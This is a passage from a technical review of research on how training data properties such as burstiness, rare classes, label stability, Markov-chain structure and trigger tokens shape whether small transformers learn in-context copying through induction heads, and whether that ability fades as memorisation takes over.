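$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial u} = -\frac{L-N}{L\,(2N+1)}$$

With 32 labels and eight pairs, the slope is −0.044, so training strengthens the link from the start. When L equals N, the slope is zero and training starts at a saddle point. Small random differences then determine whether the weights move towards copying or towards the poorer solution.

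Ordinary text should easily meet this condition, since any passage uses only a small part of the vocabulary. Reddy also points out that some language models use the same vectors to represent tokens in the input and to predict them in the output. This may supply the link from the start and make the slow phase unnecessary.

The condition has exceptions even in artificial tasks. Kapl and colleagues trained larger networks, with four or 12 layers, on contexts that always contained the same two labels, four times each, assigned at random to two characters. All of their designs reached almost perfect in-context accuracy within a million steps. However, memorization was useless in that task, so it could not remove the loss while copying slowly developed.

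### Measuring the two speeds

Reddy's first paper offered the difference in speeds as a possible explanation but measured neither speed. An obvious alternative is that a network may copy when it has no capacity left to memorise. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, set out to distinguish between these explanations. They simplified the task further by putting each item and its label into a single token, so that a head can match the query and read off the label in one step. Their transformer has one attention layer followed by an MLP. It needs no previous-token head, so it only has to learn the matching half of an induction circuit.

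Each of K items had one of two labels, and every context held 100 items, including an exact copy of the query. The network memorised the items instead of learning to copy when K was far below about 10,000, and did the opposite when K was far above it. An MLP of the same size, trained separately, memorised as many as 10,000 items almost perfectly, so limited capacity does not explain the switch.

Nguyen and Reddy derived a condition for copying from a simplified version of the network, in which the memorising part and the copying part add up to the prediction. Let c(t) be the average probability that the memorising part gives to the wrong label at time t. The gradient that builds the copying head is proportional to c(t), so it shrinks as memory improves. Over the whole of training, the copying head receives a total signal of

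$$I_K = 2\int_0^{\infty} c(t)\,dt$$

With two labels, c starts at 1/2. If memory never improved, the signal would accumulate at one unit per unit of time, without limit. Copying emerges if I_K exceeds the time the head would need to form without competition from memory.

In separate runs with the MLP alone, I_K grew roughly as K^0.7. The time needed for copying grew in proportion to the context length N, because a longer context has more items competing for attention. Setting the two equal predicts that the number of items at which the network switches to copying grows as N^(1/0.7), or N^1.43. The measured exponent in the original one-layer transformer was 1.41, so a context twice as long needs about 2.7 times as many different items before copying emerges.

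The theory also explains why identical data can lead to opposite results. The time a network needs to learn to copy depends exponentially on the head's random starting weights. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 networks with K close to the threshold, and these either learned to copy fairly early or never did. A small change in the data can therefore appear to have a large effect if it moves a network across the threshold, and results from a handful of seeds may be misleading.

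Nguyen and Reddy also tested a prediction about the mix of labels in each context. If labels occur at random, a context of 100 items typically has about 55 of one label and 45 of the other, and the query has the more common label about 55% of the time. A network that can't yet match items can therefore do slightly better than chance by guessing the more common label in the context. When Nguyen and Reddy forced every context to contain exactly 50 of each label, far fewer runs learned to copy, and the threshold rose greatly. As in the experiment on the L > N condition, the data still rewarded fully learned copying but no longer rewarded a cruder use of the context that would have led to it.

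These exponents are unlikely to carry over to language models. Nguyen and Reddy found the same linear growth with context length in a two-layer transformer, but Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues found quadratic growth in theirs. The runs also used equal frequencies. Nguyen and Reddy argue that a Zipf exponent of 1 or less would keep the loss concentrated on rare items that the network has not memorised, but they did not train on such data. In their argument, 1 is the dividing line because, as the number of classes grows, the share of the data that goes to any fixed number of common classes shrinks towards zero unless the exponent is above 1, in which case it stays above a certain level.

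### Changing one speed and leaving the data alone

If speed decides the outcome, slowing or speeding up one of the solutions should move the threshold even though the data stay the same. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) tested this in a two-layer transformer with MLPs. The training sequences came from K Markov chains, random processes in which the current symbol alone determines the probabilities of the next one. A network can memorise the K chains and work out which of them produced a sequence, or it can use an induction head to look up what followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol.

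The network memorised the chains when there were fewer than about 94, and formed an induction head first when there were more. The head took equally long to form however many chains there were, but memorisation slowed as the number grew. Gibson and colleagues then slowed the learning of the previous-token head without changing what the network could compute, and the threshold roughly doubled. When they instead sped up memorisation by telling the network which chain it was reading, the threshold rose tenfold. Both shifts were in the direction that the speed explanation predicts. This is the most direct evidence for that explanation so far, because it comes from changing the learning speeds themselves rather than from a correlation between data and outcome.

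In the same experiments, capacity helps determine which solution lasts, while speed determines which appears first. Gibson and colleagues estimate a second threshold at about 7,000 chains. Between the two thresholds, an induction head forms first but memory eventually replaces it. Above the second, the network can't store the chains well enough for memory ever to take over. The second threshold is an extrapolation, since the takeover becomes too slow to observe as the number of chains approaches it.

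### How rare items and repeats change the gradient

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) derives how several data properties affect a full two-part induction head. Each context consists of token pairs followed by a query token, and the network must predict the query's partner. Common tokens usually have the same partner in every sequence. Rare tokens are new each time, so no network can memorise them. Let f be the proportion of rare tokens and v the proportion of cases in which a common token has an unusual partner.

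In their analysis, memory for the usual partners develops first because it needs only one change to the network, while an induction head needs three that work together: attending to the previous token, matching the query, and reading out the result. Musat and colleagues proved that once this memory is complete, the gradient that builds the induction head falls to a fraction

$$f + (1-f)\,v$$

of what it would be without memory. This is simply the proportion of queries that memory gets wrong. If 10% of tokens are rare and common tokens never change partners, the head receives a tenth of the gradient. If common tokens have an unusual partner 20% of the time, it receives 28%. Rare items and changing associations thus have a similar effect, as the experiments with many classes and with several labels per character had suggested.

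The fraction plays the same role as c(t) in Nguyen and Reddy's work, but the long-run outcome is different. Their K items can all become familiar, so c(t) falls to almost zero and copying may never emerge. In the task of Musat and colleagues, new tokens always keep appearing, so memory delays the induction head but can't remove all the training signal for it. Language is probably closer to the second case, because unfamiliar names keep appearing.

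The proof depends on idealised conditions, including a very large vocabulary, fixed token vectors at right angles to one another, and contexts in which the query's usual partner never appears by chance. The experiment is small, with a single run on 16 common and 64 rare tokens. In that run, memory developed before the induction head. Keeping only the head's three components left in-context accuracy at 75%, compared with 77% for the whole network. Removing any one of the three reduced it to 5% or less.

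A second theorem concerns burstiness. If the relevant pair appears b times among many unrelated pairs, the gradient towards an induction head is b times as large as with a single appearance, because each copy contributes equally and the unrelated pairs cancel out on average. This makes Reddy's suggestion that more copies speed up copying precise, but it holds only when the copies are a small part of the context. Three examples among eight, as in the image experiments, are too many for the rule to be accurate. A name that recurs a few times in several hundred words fits it better, provided the same word follows the name each time, as the theorem assumes.

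## When in-context copying appears in few-shot training and whether it lasts

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) found by experiment three parts of the induction circuit (previous-token attention, matching and copying), nearly the same three that Musat and colleagues later found. They also tested how the data affect the time it takes to learn matching and copying. They trained two-layer transformers without MLPs on Omniglot characters. Each context held two labelled characters, and the query was one of the two. The labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so memorising them did not help and the network had to copy the label from the context.

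### Which part of the circuit waits on the data

With 50 characters and five labels, the network first learned to guess between the two labels in the context, which gave 50% accuracy. Accuracy stayed there for a while, then jumped to 99.99% as induction heads formed. Adding characters or labels delayed the jump.

To locate the delay, Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping. From the first training step, they forced some parts of the circuit to behave as they would in a finished one, and let the network learn only the rest. A simplified version of their model shows why this is informative. Suppose the three parts have strengths a, b and c, and the circuit's output is their product, which should equal 1. With a squared-error loss, the slope that drives a is

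$$-\,bc\,(1-abc)$$

If b and c are both 0.1, a receives about a hundredth of the signal it would get if they were 1. Clamping b and c at 1 therefore shows how fast the network learns a when small values of b and c aren't slowing it down.

When only the matching step was left to learn, more characters slowed learning and more labels made no difference. When only the copying step was left, more labels slowed learning and more characters made no difference. This makes sense because a head needs a more precise match to tell more characters apart and a more precise output to choose among more labels. The same comparison was not reported for the previous-token part.

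More characters favoured in-context learning in the image experiments but delayed it here. The two results are compatible if extra characters slow copying somewhat but slow memorising much more. In Gibson and colleagues' Markov-chain task, extra chains did not delay the induction head, probably because they added no new symbols to match. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder, but they did not train on text.

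### A hundred times more training

If labels stay fixed, as in the task of Chan and colleagues, a network can also memorise them, and it may stop copying after it has learned how. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of 12-layer model on 1,600 characters for up to 50 million steps. Chan and colleagues had stopped at 500,000 steps. They had seen in-context learning fade when some sequences lacked the answer, as expected, since copying can't solve those sequences. In the longer runs, every sequence was bursty, so copying could always solve the task.

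In-context accuracy still faded. It peaked after the point where the earlier study had stopped, then gradually fell while in-weights accuracy slowly rose. The training loss kept falling throughout, so it did not show that in-context accuracy was declining.

The extra steps gave the model far more chances to memorise. It had labelled each character about 10,000 times by step 500,000 and about a million times by step 50 million. If each character counts as a single input, the formula of Chan, Chen and colleagues, with 1,600 labels, gives in-weights prediction an excess loss of roughly 0.74 nats after 10,000 examples of a character and 0.01 nats after a million.

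Singh and colleagues then varied the data, with two random seeds per condition.

| Change to the data | Peak of in-context learning | Decline after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 20 drawings per character instead of 10 | higher | steeper |
| 160 drawings per character instead of 20 | lower | steeper |
| 12,800 characters instead of 1,600 | higher | gentler |
| Zipf exponent of 1 instead of 0 | much later | gentle |
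| Zipf exponent of 2 instead of 0 | none | none |

Training on more characters delayed the loss of in-context copying but did not prevent it. For the same total number of images, adding characters helped more than adding drawings of each character. With 256,000 images, 12,800 characters with 20 drawings each gave a higher peak and a gentler decline than 1,600 characters with 160 drawings each. One likely reason is that each character appeared only an eighth as often.

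Moderate skew also delayed the loss. Bratulić and colleagues report better in-context learning with a Zipf exponent of 1 than with equal frequencies, for the same total number of images. However, their skewed datasets had more than twice as many characters as the balanced ones (463 against 200 in the smallest pair), and having more characters improves in-context learning on its own, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of skew.

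To get closer to language, Singh and colleagues replaced the images with the vectors that LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta, uses to represent tokens. They grouped similar tokens into 3,200 classes of five, one of which was "Britain", "England", "Madrid", "Spanish" and "Espagne". In-context learning peaked lower and faded sooner than with images, and it faded on all eight datasets made this way. But the task was still to label items, and the sequences lacked the structure of text.

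Copying also solves the task, but Singh and colleagues propose that memorisation replaces it because attention never matches two different drawings perfectly. Copying would then always leave a little loss, which a memorised label can remove.

### What replaces copying

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the rise and fall of in-context learning in a two-layer transformer without MLPs, trained on 12,800 characters with two labelled images per context. When the correct label was missing from the context, the final network gave it only 0.08% of the time, although they had expected the network to have memorised the labels. When the correct label was in the context but next to the wrong image, the network ranked it above the other label in 98.7% of cases.

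This later strategy is called context-constrained in-weights learning. The network has stored which label belongs to a character, but it can use that memory only to choose among the labels in the context. Suppose training always paired character X with 24 and character Y with 25, and a test context swaps the two. If the query is X, a network that copies the label paired with X in the context answers 25, and one using the later strategy answers 24. On this test, copying dominated at first. Both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, and after that the later one took over completely.

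The two strategies share most of their mechanism. In both, heads in the second layer attend from the query to a label and copy it. The difference is in the first layer, where each label's position at first attended to the image before it and later attended to itself. Singh and colleagues put the final second layer into earlier snapshots of the same network. Snapshots taken after the initial plateau in training behaved almost as they had before. The second-layer heads thus persisted through the transition, but they no longer chose a label by what had come before it, so they no longer met Olsson and colleagues' definition of induction heads.

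This sharing also helps copying to appear. When Singh and colleagues randomised the labels in every sequence, so that only copying could work, the network barely improved for a long time. It learned quickly once they gave it the second layer of a network already trained on fixed labels. Training on fixed labels therefore made copying easier to learn, even though those labels do not require copying.

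That finished run had passed through a copying phase, so they repeated the test with networks trained on data that ruled copying out. Copying could still be learned with second layers taken after roughly 10 million to 32 million sequences, but not with earlier or later ones. Once a network had fully learned the later strategy, switching it to ordinary bursty data did not bring copying back. Early training data can therefore determine whether a network responds to repetition later.

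Copying appears here only if the labels are stable enough to train the shared second layer, but so hard to memorise that the later strategy develops slowly. Copying dominated for a time with 12,800 characters and 20 drawings of each, but never appeared with 1,600 characters and five drawings of each.

### Data that let copying last

Singh and colleagues summarise the competition in a small mathematical model. In simplified notation, its loss is

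$$(\ell_{\text{copy}}+\mu)\,\ell_{\text{memory}} + \alpha\, q$$

The two ℓ terms measure how far each strategy is from complete, and q is a penalty for keeping both first-layer roles at once. If μ is above zero, perfect copying still leaves a loss of μ times ℓ_memory, so training continues to build the memory strategy, and the penalty then eliminates copying. If μ is zero, either strategy can remove the loss, and the one that forms faster lasts. In simulations, copying rose and then fell with μ at 0.1, but lasted with μ at zero.

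If imperfect matching keeps μ above zero, copying should last when the match is exact. An experiment tested this by using the same drawing in the context and the query, while keeping all 20 drawings of each character across training so that memorising was no easier. Copying then persisted in the two-layer network. In a 12-layer model, it showed no sign of declining by the end of training, whereas in the ordinary run it had begun to decline.

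Bratulić and colleagues also found that exact copies made in-context learning steadier over runs of up to a million steps. But in their small three-layer model, in-context learning faded even with exact copies, as did the attention from the query to the correct label. One possible reason is that a tenth of their sequences did not contain the answer, so copying alone could never remove the loss. In the runs where copying lasted, every sequence contained the answer. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. It matters for language because text contains many exact repeats but also many first mentions. In three text corpora, Bratulić and colleagues counted an average of between 1.5 and 25 repeats of 10-, 15- or 20-token sequences per 2,048-token window, depending on the corpus and the sequence length.

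They also tried to make memorising harder by treating each of 3,600 drawings as its own class, instead of sorting them into 200 characters. In-context learning then appeared where it hadn't before. But this change both increases the number of labels to memorise and makes the matching context image the same drawing as the query, apart from some cropping and flipping.

Their hardest test used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. The recordings came from people imagining movements, such as moving a hand or foot. The model trained on four datasets and then classified recordings from a fifth, given three labelled examples of each of three movements. The examples and the query came from different people. The table shows accuracy in per cent on three held-out datasets, where guessing gives 33%.

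| Training sequences | BNCI | HGD | Zhou |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursty | 33.5 | 33.2 | 33.8 |
| Bursty, some labels swapped | 35.2 | 34.8 | 38.8 |
| Bursty, some labels swapped, exact copies | 37.6 | 39.7 | 47.7 |

Burstiness alone had no effect. Swapping the labels in 10 to 15% of sequences, as in the character task, helped a little, and adding exact copies helped more. The gains were modest on two of the three datasets. Bratulić and colleagues chose the proportions of swaps and copies that worked best on each dataset, so some of the improvement may come from tuning. They did not report results for exact copies without swapped labels, so it is unclear whether both are necessary. The table gives a single accuracy for each condition, so it can't show whether the ability would last through longer training.

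### Why Reddy's small network showed no fading

Reddy observed no such decline in the two-layer network described earlier, where memorisation stopped once copying had removed the loss. Two features of the set-up probably explain this. Items of the same class were almost identical, so the match was nearly exact and copying left very little loss for memorisation to reduce. Reddy also trained with plain gradient descent and does not mention the penalty on large weights that researchers often add.

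Such a penalty can make copying fade even if the match is exact. In the simplified network of Nguyen and Reddy, let w be the strength of the copying head's vote for the label it finds. Once copying has formed, the loss is approximately

$$c\,e^{-w}+\frac{\lambda w^2}{2}$$

where λ sets the penalty and c falls from 1 towards zero as memory improves. Without the penalty, w keeps growing and copying stays. The factor e^(−w) meanwhile makes further memorisation extremely slow. With the penalty, the best w satisfies we^w = c/λ. If λ is 0.001 and the network has memorised nothing, w is about 5.2, and the copying head by itself would give the correct label a probability of 99.5%. By the time c has fallen to 0.001, w is down to about 0.57 and that probability to 64%. Copying fades because the loss it saves no longer outweighs the penalty. In their one-layer transformer, Nguyen and Reddy saw fading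 when they penalised the attention weights more heavily than the MLP weights.

Both studies suggest that a penalty on the parts that memorise protects copying, although their results at first seem opposed. In the 2023 study, a moderate penalty on all the weights seemed to stop the fading. When Singh and colleagues penalised only the attention layers, copying still faded, but when they penalised only the MLPs or the image network, it lasted better. The penalty can't fully explain the fading, however, because copying in the 12-layer model also faded with no penalty. Imperfect matching and competition for the first layer are more likely explanations there.

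### What a short run can hide

A comparison at a single point in training cannot separate when copying appears, how strong it becomes and how soon it declines. Near the peak, increasing the number of drawings per character from 10 to 20 appears only to help copying, but it also makes the later decline steeper. With 12,800 characters, copying can seem permanent if training ends before the slow decline is visible. Chan and colleagues' results on burstiness and rare classes are therefore good evidence about the first 500,000 steps, but weaker evidence about which strategy training on such data eventually produces.

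Stopping training early can also make a data property look less favorable to in-context learning than it is. In the long runs, a Zipf exponent of 1 considerably delayed the peak in in-context learning, so Chan and colleagues may have measured weak in-context learning at that exponent partly because it had not yet peaked. The long runs used fewer characters, however, so the timing may not carry over. In-context learning can also come second. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025) reports that a model predicting points on sine curves relied first on its weights and later on the context.

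Even a long training run may not show a network's final state. When Singh and colleagues trained two-layer networks with MLPs on 12,800 characters with five drawings each, in-context learning faded and then came back.

None of these experiments used a language model trained on text. In 2023 Singh and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet documented this kind of fading in large language models, and suggested that the many different words in text and their skewed frequencies might be delaying it. The evidence described earlier from models trained on text suggests that in-context copying lasts. In the models of Olsson and colleagues, the gain from context lasted until training ended, and fully trained open models still contain heads with high prefix-matching scores on random tokens. Those scores are stronger evidence than the gain from context, because a model that had switched to context-constrained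 recall would also gain from context.

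## Markov chains and trigger words

In the labelling tasks, copying from the right place always gave the correct answer. Researchers have also built token sequences in which a network predicts every token and copying often fails, as it does in ordinary text. In these sequences, researchers can still control how much copying helps the network.

### A new chain for every sequence

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) used Markov chains, as Gibson and colleagues later did. A table of probabilities defines each chain, with a row for each current symbol and a column for each possible next symbol. Edelman and colleagues drew a new table for each training sequence, with all possible rows equally likely. Because no table repeats, a network can't use what it has stored about earlier sequences to work out which symbol tends to follow which in the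 current one. Most of the experiments used two or three symbols and sequences of 100 tokens, and larger alphabets gave similar results.

Edelman and colleagues illustrate the task with this sequence of three symbols:

$$1\;\,0\;\,1\;\,1\;\,2\;\,0\;\,2\;\,1\;\,1\;\,0\;\,1\;\,1\;\,1\;\,1\;\,2$$

The simplest way to predict the next symbol is to give each one a probability of one third. A better way is to count how often each symbol has appeared so far, which is nine times for 1 and three times each for 0 and 2. The best way is to look only at what came after earlier occurrences of the current symbol, 2. There were two of these, and a 0 came after one and a 1 after the other. If j has followed i on c_ij of the N_i earlier occasions, and there are k symbols, the best estimate of the probability that j comes next is

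$$\frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+k}$$

The 1 is added because all rows were equally likely before the sequence began. The next symbol was 0, and the last column of the table gives the loss on it.

| Predictor | 0 | 1 | 2 | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.10 |
| Single-token counts | 20% | 60% | 20% | 1.61 |
| Pair counts | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.92 |

Single-token counts do worse than guessing here, but they do better on average.

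A transformer with two attention layers, each with one head, learned the three methods in this order. Its predictions were uniform at first and soon matched the single-token counts. They stayed there for a long time, while the loss hardly fell, and then quickly switched to matching the pair counts. By the end, the first head attended to the previous token, and the second attended to every token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current symbol. In the example, the second head would divide its attention equally between the 0 and the 1 that followed the earlier 2s. Edelman and colleagues call the second head a statistical induction head, because it reproduces the proportions in the context instead of copying a single token. A one-layer transformer's predictions never matched the pair counts, even with ten times as much training.

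The image experiments left open whether an induction head can form when copying often fails, and these results partly answer that question. For a randomly drawn row with k symbols, the chance that the same symbol follows both times is 2/(k + 1) on average. With three symbols that is one half, compared with one third for a blind guess. An induction head therefore formed even though copying from a single earlier occurrence would have been wrong about half the time. This was possible because each symbol appears dozens of times in a sequence, so the head can average over many earlier cases.

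### When counting single symbols delays the head

Learning single-token counts might help or hinder a network in learning pair counts. Edelman and colleagues tested this with two kinds of Markov chain. In a "doubly stochastic" chain, all symbols are equally common in the long run, so single-token counts don't help predict the next symbol, but pair counts still can. In a "unigram-optimal" chain, the next symbol does not depend on the current one, so single-token counts are all there is to learn.

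Networks trained only on doubly stochastic chains had no long plateau. They formed an induction head sooner and also predicted ordinary chains well. Edelman and colleagues then added unigram-optimal chains, a quarter of the new mixture, while keeping the same doubly stochastic sequences. Despite this extra training, the head formed later on average over ten random seeds, though the final loss was slightly lower. In an earlier version of the experiment with two symbols, the researchers gradually varied the usefulness of single-token counts, and the networks learned faster when the counts were less useful.

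This seems to contradict Reddy's results, in which copying became much harder to learn when guessing a label from the context no longer helped. The difference may depend on whether the network has another initial signal for learning to copy. In Reddy's balanced task, the initial slope of the loss was zero. In the simplified network that Edelman and colleagues analysed, the first training step moves the second layer towards matching even when single-token counts are useless. A crude strategy may therefore help when it supplies an initial signal that is otherwise missing, but hinder when it only removes some of the loss that would have driven the network to a better solution. Neither study tested this explanation.

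### Trigger characters in Shakespeare

A network cannot memorise anything about the individual chains in this task, whereas a language model needs both stored knowledge and context. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) designed a task that requires both. They measured how often each of 65 characters follows every other in a sample of Shakespeare, and generated 256-character sequences from these frequencies, except after a few "trigger" characters in each sequence. Within a sequence, each trigger is always followed by the same output character, which is drawn anew for each sequence.

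Suppose the triggers are "a" and "t". In one sequence, "b" might follow every "a" and "s" every "t", while the next sequence has different outputs. Once a trigger has appeared, a network can predict its later outputs with certainty, but only by using what followed it earlier in the sequence. For all other characters, the network needs Shakespeare's character-pair statistics, which it can store in its weights.

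Two-layer transformers predicted the repeated outputs with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in every sequence, and 95% when they changed at random. A one-layer transformer reached about 55%. The attention patterns in the two-layer networks showed a previous-token head and an induction head.

The choice of triggers determined how general the induction head was. A head trained with fixed triggers responded only to those characters, while one trained with random triggers responded to any character that had appeared before. Only the second head follows the rule for any A, and the first would presumably get a low prefix-matching score on random tokens. Training data that reward copying can therefore still produce a head that copies only after a few familiar tokens.

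The more general head took longer to learn. Training was also slower when there were fewer triggers or when the fixed triggers were less common. Bietti and colleagues investigated why by tracking the weights of a simplified network, with some weights fixed at their random starting values. Fewer or rarer triggers mainly slowed the output step, in which the head turns the token it attends to into a prediction, probably because the data contained fewer outputs to learn from. Random triggers seemed mainly to slow the matching step, because the head had to recognise more characters. This fits Singh and colleagues' finding that more characters slowed matching.

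Rarity seems to have the opposite effect here to the one Chan and colleagues found for rare classes, whose fixed labels were hard to memorise. A trigger's output changes from sequence to sequence, so there is no fixed answer to memorise, and a rarer trigger only gives the head fewer examples to learn from. The "rare" triggers were the sixth to tenth most common characters, so the experiment provides little evidence about a long tail of rare words.

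The choice of outputs also mattered. Bietti and colleagues drew them either uniformly from all 65 characters or from the trigger's usual successors. Networks trained on uniform outputs did well on both kinds, while those trained on usual successors did worse when tested on uniform outputs. Usual successors are less varied, and a network can already predict many of them from its weights. For example, "q" is almost always followed by "u", so if "q" is a trigger, copying the "u" from earlier in the sequence hardly lowers the loss. Bietti and colleagues suggest that such outputs give the induction head little training signal. They found that the matching and output steps developed less well on this data, while the previous-token step developed about equally well on both kinds of data.

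With random triggers, the copied character can differ from the one that the stored pair statistics favor. The network often used the copied character when the pair statistics made it unlikely, but tended to rely on the pair statistics when the copied character was already one of their top predictions.

### Building the head from the output backwards

The network learned the pair statistics of Shakespeare before it formed the induction head. Within the head, it had to learn the output step first. When Bietti and colleagues froze that step, training the attention weights achieved nothing. The network could learn the output step even while attention was spread evenly over the whole context, because the output of a repeated trigger has always appeared there already. A network can therefore learn to raise the probability of characters in the context before it can find the right one. This is close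 to the label guessing in Reddy's task, and here too it helped the network learn to copy.

The positions of the triggers also left a mark. The first occurrence of a trigger usually comes early in a sequence, and the previous-token head learned to work at early positions much faster than at later ones. Wang and Sato (2024), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, trace this weakness to the way the network represents position. Bietti and colleagues gave each position its own vector, so the network had to learn "look one back" separately at every position. Wang and Sato showed that a network that represents the distance between tokens instead can learn the step once and use it throughout the sequence. (*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) uses a similar trigger task to study the distances between triggers.)

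### Why fixed pair statistics are not enough

Without triggers, the Shakespeare task would consist only of pair statistics that are the same in every sequence. Wang and Sato argue that no induction head would then form, because such sequences often lack consistent repeats, but they did not test this. Their explanation can't be quite right, because induction heads do form on the sequences of Edelman and colleagues, which also consist only of pair statistics and have repeats that are far from consistent.

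Copying has lasting value only if the pair statistics differ between sequences. If "h" follows "t" 30% of the time in every sequence, a network that has stored this figure gets no new information from an earlier "th" in the context, so r equals p in the formula for the value of a copy and the saving is zero. The same is true of a pair that repeats 99% of the time in every sequence. If "h" instead follows "t" 5% of the time in some sequences and 80% in others, an earlier "th" is evidence of which kind of sequence this is. An induction head could still be useful before the network has learned the global statistics, but in these experiments the network learned them first.

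### A limited set of chains

Training sequences can also come from a fixed collection of chains, which is a case between using one chain for all sequences and a new chain for each. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that Edelman and colleagues did not cover this case because they assumed unlimited data. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on collections of between four and 2,048 chains with ten symbols each. Every training sequence was a new sample of 512 tokens from one of the chains. They then tested the networks on chains from the collection and on new ones.

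As in the task of Gibson and colleagues, a network can work out which stored chains could have produced the context (recall) or estimate the probabilities from the context alone (inference). If w_n is the probability that the sequence comes from chain n, and T_n(i, j) is the probability that j follows i in that chain, the prediction by recall is

$$P(j\mid i)=\sum_n w_n\,T_n(i,j)$$

Either method can use single-token counts or pair counts, which makes four methods in all. A statistical induction head uses inference from pair counts, with the same formula as before.

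Networks trained on few chains relied on recall and did badly on new chains. After 839 training steps, the error on new chains fell slowly as the number of training chains rose to 64, and then dropped abruptly. Above 64, the error was almost the same on familiar and new chains. This threshold is not far from the one of about 94 chains that Gibson and colleagues found.

Park and colleagues also found that in-context inference could fade. With 128 chains, the error on new chains fell sharply after about 600 steps but later rose, while the error on familiar chains did not. With 64 chains, a mixture of the four methods described the network's predictions almost perfectly, and the weight in the mixture shifted slowly from inference to recall after about 1,000 steps.

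A rough calculation shows why recall eventually beats inference. Having to identify one of 64 chains adds at most ln 64, or 4.2 nats, to a perfect recall method's loss over the whole sequence, which is less than 0.01 nats per token. An inference method has to estimate the probabilities for all ten symbols. By the end of 512 tokens it has seen each symbol about 50 times, and the errors in its estimates still add a little under 0.1 nats per token. Even with 2,048 chains, the added loss for recall would be only about 0.015 nats per token. Recall is therefore the better method on familiar chains at every number of chains that Park and colleagues tried, and more chains favour the induction head only by making recall harder.

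The threshold depends heavily on the network and the alphabet. In a network with vectors four times as long, pair-count inference appeared only with about 1,000 chains, 16 times as many. Park and colleagues conclude that the wider network learned recall faster. If the same holds for text, larger models would need more varied data to form induction heads, but the experiment compared only a few very small networks.

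When the chains had two symbols instead of ten, inference almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains. A two-symbol chain is defined by only two numbers, whereas a ten-symbol chain needs 90, so the collection was much easier to store. The networks of Edelman and colleagues did form induction heads with two symbols, but they were never trained on the same chain twice.

Park and colleagues also used tokens that each represented both the current symbol and the transition that led to it. With these tokens, a network could use pair statistics by counting tokens, and it no longer needed one head to record the previous token for another. Whether a network needs an induction head to use pair statistics therefore depends partly on how the data are divided into tokens.

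Most of this evidence comes from the network's predictions. For example, Park and colleagues checked whether shuffling the context changed the predictions, as it should if the network uses adjacent pairs. They also recovered the stored chains from the MLP layers during recall but not during inference. Their evidence on attention is more preliminary, so the evidence is stronger for which method the network uses than for which heads carry it out.

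### Analogies without copying

Some tasks that look like in-context learning don't need an induction head. Given a list of countries with their capitals and then another country, a language model will often supply the right capital. The examples seem to teach it the task, but the context doesn't contain the answer, so the model can't copy it.

Wibisono and Wang (2024), in *From Unstructured Data to In-Context Learning*, showed that continuous bag of words (CBOW), a much older kind of model, can complete a prompt that lists countries with their capitals. CBOW has no attention and ignores word order. It predicts a word from the average of the vectors of the other words in the sentence. If "Japan" and "Tokyo" often occur in the same sentences, the word "Japan" in the prompt is enough to make "Tokyo" likely. The examples help only by making capitals in general more likely than, say, currencies.

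Transformers may not solve a task this way even if it can be solved this way, as Wibisono and Wang acknowledge. They compared CBOW with a five-layer transformer on an artificial corpus. A capital could appear anywhere in a sentence relative to its country, but a country's three-letter Olympic code always came directly after the country. The table gives accuracy by the number of examples in the prompt.

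| Model | Task | 1 example | 3 examples | 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | Capitals | 81% | 78% | 65% |
| CBOW | Olympic codes | 15% | 59% | 79% |
| Transformer | Capitals | 0% | 34% | 7% |
| Transformer | Olympic codes | 100% | 78% | 99% |

The transformer mostly failed on capitals, which CBOW could learn from co-occurrence alone, and did well on codes, where the prompt had the same order as the corpus. It didn't need to copy the answer in either task, since it could store each country's capital or code in its weights. Good performance on such prompts is therefore poor evidence of an induction head.

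Other tasks in the same study do require a network to repeat a token from the context. In sequences of the form "abca", the last token repeats the first. Transformers that represented position learned this perfectly, but their accuracy fell to zero when the first tokens in the test sequences had never come first in training. The network learned to repeat only tokens it had seen in that role, which resembles the fixed triggers of Bietti and colleagues.

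Repetition in a fixed pattern can also teach the wrong rule. Wibisono and Wang trained transformers on sequences like "abacdcefe", in which the third token of every group repeats the first. They then tested the networks on "abbcddef", in which the third token repeats the second. The networks never continued with "f", however many examples came before. The training data contained plenty of repetition, but always in the same pattern, so the networks could predict it without learning a more flexible rule.

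### Tasks that force copying

A network must use the context to do well on the Markov-chain and trigger tasks. In the task of Edelman and colleagues, only the context contains information about the current chain. In the trigger task, copying is the only way to be sure of the output after a repeated trigger. On ordinary text, however, a language model can lower its loss for a long time by learning spelling, grammar and common phrases instead. An induction head that forms readily in these tasks might therefore form later in text, or not at all if useful repeats are too scarce, depending on the text's word-pair statistics.

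Repeats are also far more common in these tasks. In a 100-token sequence with three symbols, each symbol appears about 33 times, while a name in a news article may appear only three or four times. With so few cases, careful counting helps little. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the formula for pair counts would give B a probability of only 2/50,001 after a single earlier "A B". A useful induction head in a language model has to raise B's probability much more than that from one example. It can do so because the successors of a word in real text are not equally likely beforehand, and a name that has appeared once will often appear again in the same form.

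## Varied distances between repeats, and the positional shortcut

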